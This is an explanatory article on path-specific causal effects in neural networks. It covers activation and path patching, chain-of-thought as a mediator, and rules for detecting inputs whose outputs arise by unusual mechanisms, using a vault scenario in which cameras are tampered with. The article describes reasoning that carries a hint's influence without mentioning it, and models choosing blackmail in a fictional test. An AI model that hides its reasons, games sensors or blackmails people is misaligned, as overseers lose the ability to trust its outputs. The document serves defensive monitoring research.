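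The antibiotics effect cannot be identified from data because pneumonia is a recanting witness. The arrows from AZT to pneumonia and from pneumonia to survival are open, while the path from pneumonia through antibiotics to survival is blocked. To compute the effect, we need each patient's pneumonia status both with AZT, for the direct arrow to survival, and without AZT, for the arrow to antibiotics. Avin and colleagues chose the name because such a variable is like a witness who changes their story.

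The painkillers effect passes the test because, although headaches have an open path from AZT, their only path to survival runs through painkillers and is blocked. To calculate the effect, we therefore need to consider headaches only as they would be without AZT. We can do this with one experiment that sets both AZT and headaches and another that records how common headaches are without AZT.

We can also see the difference by moving the blocks upstream. If all the arrows out of a variable are blocked, we can block the arrows into it instead. The block on painkillers moves back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. The block on antibiotics moves back to the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics and stops there, because pneumonia has another outgoing arrow that is open. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments identify an effect only if every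 block can move back to an arrow that leaves X. X also takes two values in such an effect, but this is harmless because the experimenter chooses both.

### Why unlimited experiments do not help

Avin and colleagues prove the negative result with two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about a counterfactual. We can adapt their numbers to AZT. Suppose the patients fall into three groups of equal size that nobody can tell apart in advance:

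| Group | Model 1: pneumonia without AZT | Model 1: pneumonia with AZT | Model 2: pneumonia without AZT | Model 2: pneumonia with AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. Suppose also that doctors give antibiotics to exactly the patients who have pneumonia, and that patients die only if they have pneumonia and get no antibiotics. Then any experiment that sets AZT, pneumonia or antibiotics has the same results in both models.

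Suppose everyone gets AZT, but only the patients who would have received antibiotics without AZT get them. In model 1, groups 2 and 3 get pneumonia and neither gets antibiotics, so two thirds of patients die. In model 2, group 3 gets antibiotics, so only a third die. Nobody dies at the reference, so the path-specific effect on survival is −2/3 in model 1 and −1/3 in model 2. A larger trial would measure the rates of pneumonia more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the patients who get pneumonia with AZT are the same ones who get it without AZT.

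An extra assumption can make the effect identifiable. For example, model 1 is impossible if AZT never prevents pneumonia. Robins and Richardson show in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010) that the effect is also identifiable if the witness's two values are independent, or if one is a fixed function of the other. But these two assumptions lead to different formulas, and we can't choose between them using data on the variables in the graph. Robins and Richardson advise against adopting such an assumption just to get an answer.

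### Replies to the charge that the assumption is untestable

Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, object to natural effects because no one can test cross-world independence. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. Naimi and colleagues add that no public-health measure could give people the mediator value they would have had under a different exposure, and they recommend controlled direct effects instead. That advice is sensible for choosing a policy, but not for explaining why a particular outcome occurred.

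Robins and Richardson observe that experiments to test ordinary causal claims are often unethical or infeasible too, so the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than critics suggest. But an analyst could be wrong about a natural effect indefinitely, because no experiment on the variables in the graph would reveal the mistake, even if cost and ethics were no obstacle.

One reply is to split the treatment into parts that someone could manipulate separately. Robins and colleagues develop Pearl's example in which X is smoking, M is high blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other components of cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. This outcome could occur in a single world, and if nothing confounds blood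 pressure and heart attacks, its average can be predicted by applying the mediation formula to data from an ordinary trial of quitting smoking. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are available, researchers can check the prediction in a new trial.

These separable effects make a claim about mediation refutable, but they require a treatment that can be split into components acting along different paths. Robins and Richardson describe a case where the treatment doesn't split this way, because nicotine itself acts both on receptors in the neck that control blood pressure and on identical receptors in the heart. To separate the two paths, they have to imagine chemically tagged nicotine and a "nano-cage" that keeps it away from the neck. Splitting the treatment also doesn't make a natural effect identifiable if it has a recanting witness. If nicotine and the other components both affect the witness,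 a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure something useful, but not the original natural effect.

The other main reply is to use interventional effects, which are defined by drawing each person's mediator value at random from the population distribution of M(x*) instead of using their own M(x*). These effects can be identified without assuming cross-world independence. But the random draw breaks the link between a person's own mediator value and their outcome, so the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect.

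For example, suppose that treatment changes M from 0 to 1 in half the population, but M doesn't affect their outcome Y. In the other half, M is always 0, but setting it to 1 would change Y from 0 to 1. Treatment affects nobody's outcome through M. But if we draw M from the treated distribution, half of the second group get M = 1, and the average outcome rises from 0 to 0.25. We could avoid this by drawing M separately within each half, but only if we could tell the halves apart. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, therefore warns against interpreting interventional indirect effects as mechanisms unless they meet further conditions. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) compares all three effects and finds that, without extra assumptions, only the natural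 indirect effect is sure to be zero when nobody has a mediated effect.

In *Recanting twins*, Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024) instead draw a random replacement for the recanting witness. The resulting effects add up to the total effect, and they equal the natural effects when there is no recanting witness. This is a better compromise for studying populations, but it still discards the individual's own value, which we need to explain a single output.

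### Running the same network twice

Robins and Greenland had already described an experiment that would reveal a nested counterfactual directly. As Robins and Richardson recount it, we would set X to its reference value, record the mediator, and return each subject to their state before the experiment. We would then set X to its new value and the mediator to its recorded value, and observe the outcome. This experiment is usually impossible with people, most obviously when the outcome is death.

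Path-specific effects are easy to identify in a neural network. Computing an output doesn't change the weights, so each run starts from the same state, and we can run the same input as often as we like. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out that the difficulties of causal analysis in networks are almost the opposite of those elsewhere. The causal model is completely known, and researchers can read every value and make long chains of interventions quickly.

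Nabi and Benkeser show how much it helps to know M(x*) in advance. For a mediator with two values, they rewrite natural effects as mixtures of ordinary controlled effects, using a marker that reveals each person's M(x*) before treatment. In a vaccine trial, such a marker would show who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. They don't claim that suitable markers exist in most studies. For a deterministic network, we can get the same information by running the network on the reference input and recording M(x*).

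A recanting witness doesn't prevent the calculation either. In the previous section's example, Z was a recanting witness for the path X → Z → W → Y, since W received Z's new value of 2 and Y received Z's reference value of 0. In a network, we get both values by running the new input and the reference input, then pass each value to the function that should receive it. In the AZT trial, we couldn't learn how each patient's two pneumonia values go together, but here we have both. Path patching carries out this calculation in large networks.

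We compute the nested counterfactual directly, so we don't need to rely on any of the four assumptions behind the mediation formula. The result applies to a single input, so it is more specific than the population average the formula gives. If we estimate the average effect over the trusted set from a sample, there will be sampling error, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

This requires full access to the network, because someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't set the internal values. If the network uses random numbers, McGrath and colleagues suggest adding them to the causal graph as extra sources of noise. We can then repeat a run exactly by reusing the same numbers. The calculation covers only what happens inside the network. How a robber's actions change the picture that reaches the network depends on the outside world, so the usual difficulties of identification apply.

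### Choices that full access does not settle

We still have to choose the variables. Suppose the OR circuit works by adding H1 and H2 and outputting 1 if the sum is at least 1. If we choose this sum as our only internal variable, there is just one path from input to output. Relative to (0,0), the effect along this path is 1 for both the input with the diamond and the input with the tampered camera. Both effects are correct, but unlike the effects through H1 and H2, they don't distinguish the two inputs. Choosing the smallest possible units isn't an obvious solution, because single parameters and neurons often have no clear meaning. Because the right unit of analysis was unclear, McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, though they thought these were probably too coarse.

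Even with full access to a network, we still have to choose a reference input, and the calculation gives an exact answer for whichever one we choose. Several explanations of what the network is doing can also fit, even when we know every value in it.

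## Measuring path effects inside a neural network

Most experiments on path effects in networks use transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Attention heads move information between tokens' vectors, and small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each vector separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later components can use the output of any earlier one. The last step turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the logits determine the probabilities. In a causal graph of the model, the heads and MLPs are variables, and the residual stream provides the arrows between them.

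### Activation patching

Activation patching means running a network on one input while replacing an internal value with the value it had on another input. To find the natural indirect effect through one attention head, we need three runs:

1. Run the network on the reference input and record the output.
2. Run it on the new input and store the head's value.
3. Run it on the reference input again, overwrite the head's value with the stored one, and recompute everything downstream.

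The effect is the output of the third run minus the output of the first. To measure the natural direct effect, we instead run the new input while holding the head at its reference value. Each extra head takes one more run, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, takes 146 runs for each pair of inputs.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an approximation called attribution patching, which takes less compute because it needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes how fast the output changes with each internal value, and multiplying this rate by the change in the value estimates the effect. The estimate assumes the output responds linearly. If the OR circuit used a hard threshold, the rate would be zero almost everywhere, and attribution patching would miss both paths.

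### Path patching

Overwriting a head changes what every later component receives from it, so activation patching measures all the paths leaving the head together. Path patching sends the replaced value only to chosen downstream components. To measure the effect of a sending head through one receiving head:

1. Run the reference input and store the value of every head.
2. Run the new input and store the sender's value.
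3. Run the reference input with the sender overwritten and every other head held at its stored reference value. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the reference input once more, with the sender back to normal and the receiver overwritten with the value from step 3. Recompute everything after the receiver.

If the receiver is the output itself, the third run already gives the answer.

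We can compare the two methods on the earlier example, where Z = 2X, W = 3Z + X and Y = Z + 5W, with X going from 0 to 1. Activation patching on Z sets it to 2 everywhere, so W = 6 and Y = 2 + 30 = 32. Path patching from Z to W also makes W = 6, but Y still receives Z = 0, so Y = 30. The difference of 2 is the effect of Z on Y that does not go through W.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input, computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path. If we set some of these copies to the new input and the rest to the reference input, the change in the output is the path-specific effect as Pearl defined it. A deep network has too many paths to test one by one, so researchers test them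 in groups.

### From gender bias to circuits

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied natural effects to language models, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". In their worked example, GPT-2 assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt but set individual neurons to the values they take when the prompt says "man". They ran similar tests on attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

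In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. The heads' separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect, but the neurons' separate effects summed to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons were patched together. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore have missed most of their combined effect, as in the example of the patient who needed both the treatment and the aspirin.

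Vig and colleagues suggested path-specific effects as a next step. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the right name (here, Mary) over the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They replaced activations from such sentences with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names, and worked backwards from the output. They first patched the paths from each attention head straight to the logits and found three heads that copy a name into the answer. They then patched the paths into those three heads and found four more, which steer them away from the repeated name. The full explanation has 26 heads, including some that detect the repetition and some that make the right answer less likely.

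Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested explanations the opposite way, by changing every path that an explanation leaves out and checking whether the model's performance stays the same. They studied induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence as it continued before, in a small two-layer transformer. In the simplest explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. This explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the behavior, and adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%. One reason for the shortfall was that an induction head also did what they call parroting, making a token more likely just because it had already appeared and was of a kind that often repeats.

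Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed using such explanations as detectors. If a set of paths accounts for a behavior throughout training but later stops doing so, a detector could flag the output as having a different "reason" even if it looks the same. They also note that an explanation can do well on average but fail badly on a few inputs, which the network may handle by a separate mechanism. Those few failures are more informative for a detector than the average is.

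Much of the later work automates the search. Edge attribution patching, for instance, applies the gradient approximation to every arrow in the graph and keeps the arrows with the largest estimated effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated their method only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioral tests miss.

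### What to put in place of the original value

To remove a component's influence, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average value. They found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, and later components may rely on its usual value. One name always occurs twice in their task sentences, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model uses to solve the task. They therefore averaged over the sentences with three different names.

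A third option is a matched input that differs from the original only in the feature of interest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this with random noise when looking for the attention heads that use the value of N in the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number and GPT-2 tends to continue with a larger one. The table shows the probability that GPT-2 small continues with any number at all, which is 88.1% without intervention.

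| Heads changed | Noise added to N | Another number in place of N |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The two heads looked important under noise because they apparently help the model recognize that N is a number. A matched number preserves that information, so using one identifies the heads that depend on which number N is. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. For the vault, a matched reference would differ in whether someone has rigged the cameras and otherwise be as similar as possible.

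The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a value from a run with the behavior into a run without it tests whether the value is enough to produce the behavior, while the reverse patch tests whether the behavior needs that value. Suppose the OR circuit has both causes present in one run and neither in the other. Putting H1 = 1 into the run with neither cause raises the output from 0 to 1, but putting H1 = 0 into the run with both causes changes nothing, because H2 is still 1. The aspirin patient shows the opposite pattern, since only taking the aspirin away has an effect. Wang and colleagues removed information from working sentences and found that some heads take over the copying only when others stop, so a component can matter more than its removal suggests.

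### What to measure at the output

Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the two names as their measure. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that predicts only that a name comes next, cancels out. The probability of the right name, which averaged 49%, also depends on every other word the model could choose. A measure that covers the whole distribution of next words would be affected by even more components, many of them irrelevant to the choice between names.

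Averaging can hide effects too. If a path raises the score by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0, while the average size of its effect is 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the measure Wang and colleagues used to check their circuit allows this kind of cancellation. Cancellation is sometimes useful because it can remove the influence of tendencies unrelated to the task. But a detector that judges one input at a time must use the effect on that input.

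The scale of the measure can create an interaction. Suppose two neurons each triple the ratio of "he" to "she". Measured as a proportional change, each effect is 2, but together the neurons multiply the ratio by 9, an effect of 8. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add. This could explain some of the gap that Vig and colleagues found between separate and joint neuron effects, though they report that their findings held up under other measures.

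### Which parts to treat as mediators

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. We want to know whether a concept of toxicity caused the refusal or only a superficial cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. To find out, we need a mediator that encodes only one of them.

A whole layer is easy to patch, but doing so doesn't separate the different kinds of information it carries. Single neurons and heads are more specific, and they are already part of the network, so finding them takes no extra tools. But one neuron or head may have several functions, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to test. This matters when comparing the reasons for two outputs. Both could show a large effect through the head that did both induction and parroting,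 and so match perfectly at the level of heads, even though one came from induction and the other from parroting.

Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned features, many of which people can interpret. These features can separate concepts that share neurons. But the autoencoder is not part of the model, so an error in what it learned becomes an error in the causal graph.

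The location of an effect can also depend on the type of mediator. Vig and colleagues found that neurons had their strongest effects in the first layers and attention heads in the middle ones, though they measured the two on different datasets. A claim that two inputs use the same path should therefore specify the mediators.

### States the network would never reach by itself

A patched network combines values from two inputs, and the combination may be one that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the center. They prove that patching every pair of states coordinate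 by coordinate will produce at least one state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common intervention methods, tested on real networks, all produced states measurably different from natural ones.

Measuring path-specific effects carries this risk by design. If no real input includes both the diamond and a rigged camera, measuring the effect of rigging relative to (1,0) puts the OR circuit into the state (1,1), which it would otherwise never enter.

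Moving a state outside its natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next step multiplies a state h by a matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers depend only on the sign of a value, an unusual magnitude has no effect. Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the steps in between.

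A patch can mislead by producing the expected output through an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with three units and a network that answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and natural B inputs activate none. To turn a B into an A, they add the average difference between A states and B states, as researchers often do. For one of the two B inputs, the answer changes to A, but only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens on a natural A input. An experimenter who checked only the answer would conclude that the patch had reproduced the ordinary mechanism for A.

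Patches can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the model with the same patch answers A when a context signal is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, when the signal is above it. Without the patch, the model can't answer C unless the signal is at least 1. Checking every possible context for such effects is infeasible.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where a researcher trains a method to find the directions to patch. For each patched state, they average natural states in which the relevant variables have the values the patch was supposed to produce, and penalize the patched state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a small classifier, a version of the penalty used alone cut the distance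 from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes outside the training set. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to do so. The penalty also helps little when a researcher patches a whole head, because there are no directions to train, so matched inputs are more practical in that case.

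Estimating indirect effects by reweighting ordinary runs, instead of patching, also avoids unnatural states. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* to study which MLPs produce toxic answers. When they adjusted for the topic of conversation, responsibility appeared to be spread over more of the MLPs. But estimating effects from ordinary runs requires the identification assumptions that patching avoids. Positivity is especially doubtful, as Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge, because a given question always produces the same activations.

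### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from the prompt to the answer. The prompt can also affect the answer without changing the text, so we can ask how much of its effect goes through each path. Intervening on the text is easy because we can take the reasoning written for one prompt and paste it after a different prompt.

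Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this with hints. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, with or without a line such as one reporting that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer. They studied reasoning that, according to an automated judge, didn't mention the hint. Let p(prompt, text) be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

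- NDE = p(hinted prompt, original text) − p(original prompt, original text)
- NIE = p(original prompt, hinted text) − p(original prompt, original text)

"Hinted text" is the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, but its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4b on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. When the hint appeared in the prompt's metadata, most of its effect usually did not pass through the hinted text. For a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the hinted text made the hinted answer less likely.

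Reasoning can therefore pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The evidence that the hint goes unmentioned is weaker, because the automated judge caught only 31% of mentions in a check against human labels. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on texts without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but they don't report doing so for the mediation analysis.

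The "direct" effect measured by pasting text also includes any influence that passes through the positions of the written words but not through the words themselves. When a transformer reads the original text after a hinted prompt, the internal vectors at each word of the text can pick up information from the hint, and the answer can draw on those vectors.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) patched those internal vectors at each layer, replacing the ones at the reasoning tokens with vectors from a run without reasoning, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. They compared this with the drop from patching the same number of other tokens. Their index is the first drop minus the second, divided by the sum of the two, with negative values set to zero. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

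On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average index ranged from 0.12 for one Phi model to 0 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for the larger phi-4, which had no special training in reasoning. A low score doesn't prove that a model didn't use its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that an early layer may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens, so patching the reasoning tokens at a later layer does nothing. Pasting in different text avoids this problem because it changes the words before any layer processes them, so it is the better test of the written path as a whole.

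### Randomness in the written path

Models usually choose each word of their reasoning at random from a probability distribution, so there is no single text that the model would have written without the hint. Reusing the same random numbers selects one text, but which one depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Average effects don't have this problem, because they require only a representative sample of texts for each prompt. Cross-world independence holds by construction if the random draws that produce the text are separate from those that produce the answer.

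In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one sampled text is not enough to support causal claims. They took 40 questions on which a hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they chose one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the text after it, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence, which they call "nudged reasoning". Because they chose texts that had already reached the hinted answer, the results probably overstate the effect of a typical text written with the hint.

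Edited text can be unnatural in the same way as a patched activation. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A small effect from a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the model ignored an odd sentence.

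Several studies use related interventions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, with 100 samples per question in each condition, and found that the hints influenced the answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compared the written text with the model's internal state as rival mediators. For Qwen3-8B, the internal state did better on ordinary tasks, but the text did better on tasks the paper calls "constitutive". The two routes may also use some of the same internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed features that were active both when models reasoned in writing and when they answered directly, and found similar effects in both cases.

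How much of the effect passes through the written reasoning also depends on the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step of the reasoning, removed the steps after it and made the model continue from there. The text's influence varied with the difficulty of the task. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues likewise found higher scores on arithmetic problems that took more computation. If the trusted set contains mostly hard questions, less of an easy new question's effect may pass through the written reasoning even when nothing is wrong.

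## Comparing a new input with trusted inputs by path effects

Path effects measure how much of an output came through each path. To decide whether a new input got its output in the usual way, we also need a rule for comparing its path effects with those on the trusted set. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule on a neural network. Three candidate rules, here called profile matching, sufficiency and exclusion, are built from the definitions of path effects. ARC published a fourth, the worst-case rule, in 2022, but stated it for explanations in general, not for paths.

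Let r be the reference input and x* the new input. For a set S of paths, e(S, x) is the change in f when the input changes from r to x along only the paths in S. The total effect, t(x) = f(x) − f(r), includes every path. In the OR circuit, r is (0,0). Of the trusted inputs, 60% are (1,0), where the diamond is present, and the rest are (0,0).

### Profile matching

The simplest idea is to list the effect along each of the k paths, p(x) = (e(1, x), …, e(k, x)), and find how far the new input's list is from the nearest trusted one:

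d(x*) = min over trusted x of ‖p(x*) − p(x)‖

We flag x* if this distance is unusually large, for example larger than 99% of the distances for held-out trusted inputs. Comparing x* with the nearest profile is better than comparing it with the average, because the model may use several mechanisms on trusted inputs. If half of these inputs have the profile (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of them.

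In the OR circuit, the ordinary input has the profile (1,0) and the tampered input has (0,1), so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. But the trusted set also includes inputs with no diamond, whose profile is (0,0), and the tampered input is only 1 away from those. We should therefore compare a new input x* only with trusted inputs that give the same output.

Profile matching is too sensitive to the size of effects. If a network adds numbers and someone gives it larger ones, the profile might change from (1,0) to (5,0). The new profile is 4 away from the trusted one, much further than the tampered input's profile, even though the mechanism is the same. Dividing each effect by the sum of all the effects' absolute values fixes this case, but it is impossible when every path has zero effect on its own, as for the aspirin patient.

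Harmless changes in wording may also alter the profile. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different templates for the same name-completion task produce systematically different circuits in three language models. It also notes that earlier comparisons of circuits did not settle whether these structural differences affect what the circuits do. A varied trusted set would help, but it would also widen the range of profiles that count as normal. The nearest published comparison, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), uses gradients to estimate how path weights differ between the two prompts in a pair. It does not use a trusted set.

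### Sufficiency and exclusion

Sufficiency means that the usual paths still carry nearly all of the effect, even if the details of the profile differ. We find the smallest set S of paths that carries at least 1 − ε of the average total effect on the trusted set, where ε is a small tolerance. We then compute the share that S carries on the new input, e(S, x*)/t(x*), and flag x* if this is below 1 − ε. We have to measure the effect of S by changing all its paths together, because adding up their separate effects would miss interactions like those between the GPT-2 neurons that Vig and colleagues patched.

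In the OR circuit, the average total effect on the trusted set is 0.6, and the path through H1 carries all of it, so S contains only that path. The total effect is 1 on both the ordinary input and the tampered one, and the path carries all of it on the ordinary input and none of it on the tampered one. A larger total effect does not by itself change a path's share, since a path that carries 5 out of 5 still has a share of 1.

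The smallest set differs between networks and can change during training. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines circuit size as the smallest number of components that carry a variable, as measured by swapping internal values between inputs. Thirty recurrent networks all reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but at a success threshold of 0.9 their circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. In one language model, at a threshold of 0.95, circuit size went from 2 to 3 and back during the second half of training. We therefore can't use the S found in one model to check another, and we would have to find S again after further training.

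An input can also pass the sufficiency test when something new is happening alongside the usual mechanism. For the exclusion test, we check for this by measuring e(S′, x*), where S′ contains all the paths outside S. In a real network these paths nearly always carry some effect, so we flag x* only if they carry more than they do on trusted inputs. The table includes an input with both causes at once to show how the two tests differ.

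| Input | Distance to nearest trusted profile with same output | Share carried by H1 | Effect through H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), diamond present | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1), camera tampered | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1), both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### ARC's worst-case rule

All three criteria assume that whatever happens on the trusted set is acceptable. Christiano assumes only that bad reasons for a good-looking picture, such as tampering, have a total probability of at most ε on the trusted set, which people can be confident of if they prepared the set carefully. Any collection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour could then be the complete set of good reasons, so Christiano calls it "plausibly good". The score of a new input is the smallest fraction of its behaviour that any plausibly good collection explains.

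Suppose a diamond can appear on camera for three reasons, only one of which operates at a time. Their probabilities on the trusted set are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and ε = 0.02, so a collection must account for at least 0.98.

| Reasons included | Share of trusted behaviour | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.99 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | no |

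No single reason accounts for more than 0.60, so only the first two rows qualify. Both include reasons 1 and 2, so an input that works by either reason scores 1. For an input that works by reason 3, the full collection explains everything but the collection without reason 3 explains nothing, so the minimum is 0 and the rule flags the input.

The calculation uses only the probability of reason 3, so its result would be the same whether reason 3 were tampering or an unusual reflection that makes a real diamond easier to see. Whenever the reasons are separate like this and their probabilities sum to 1, the rule flags every reason with a probability of ε or less. Lowering ε to 0.005 would stop the rule from flagging reason 3, but then people would have to be confident that bad reasons produce no more than 0.5% of the trusted behaviour.

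Xu described another remedy to Filan, in which people inspect what the detector flags and add it to a list of approved mechanisms if it is fine. Suppose the trusted set in the example has 1,000 inputs, 10 of which work by reason 3. If people confirm 11 more such inputs and add them, reason 3 accounts for 21 of 1,011 inputs, or 2.08%, and the rule no longer flags it. This works only when people have time to inspect the flagged inputs and can tell whether they are good.

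Taking the minimum also avoids an arbitrary choice. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.47, 0.015 and 0.015, the first two reasons account for only 0.97, so a sufficient set also needs one of the rare ones. A sufficiency test could therefore pass one rare reason and flag the other although nothing distinguishes them, whereas ARC's rule flags both.

The rule can flag far more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. If there are fifty good reasons, each with probability 0.02, and ε = 0.02, we can leave out any one of them, so the rule flags every input. Christiano gives the same example with a billion reasons and an ε of one in a billion, and suggests either using a smaller ε or asking the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed more like those on the trusted set. He considers these false alarms mild and manageable. But they could be the normal result in a large network, where millions of paths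 each carry a tiny share of the effect, unless we group the paths first.

### Why sub-explanations must resemble terms of a sum

Real explanations don't come as lists of separate reasons, so ARC wants to apply the rule to sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in a full explanation and ignore others. Christiano warns that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases good or bad arbitrarily.

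Suppose the explanation is that diamonds cause pictures of diamonds, and that the new input has a moth on the vault wall. We can split the explanation into one for vaults with a moth and one for vaults without. If moths are rare, the explanation for vaults without a moth accounts for nearly all the trusted behaviour, so it is plausibly good, but it doesn't cover the new input. Every input has some rare detail like the moth, so the rule would flag every input. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives this argument with an arbitrary event in place of the moth.

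Christiano's post describes the opposite danger, that an unrestricted choice would always allow some plausibly good reason to explain the new input. A rule that took the best sub-explanation would have this problem and never flag anything. ARC's rule takes the worst, so with an unrestricted choice it would flag everything. In both cases, the result would not depend on the mechanism.

ARC considers two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to say that an explanation that mentions the presence or absence of a moth, but never uses it, covers inputs both with and without a moth. The second is to find a single explanation first and then allow only subsets of it. Path effects fit the second approach, because the causal graph fixes the list of paths before the new input arrives. We can leave out the path through H1, but we can't leave it out only when there is a moth. This protection weakens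 as the graph gets finer. If a network handled each case with its own neuron, like a lookup table, leaving out paths would be the same as leaving out cases.

### Path effects and explained variance

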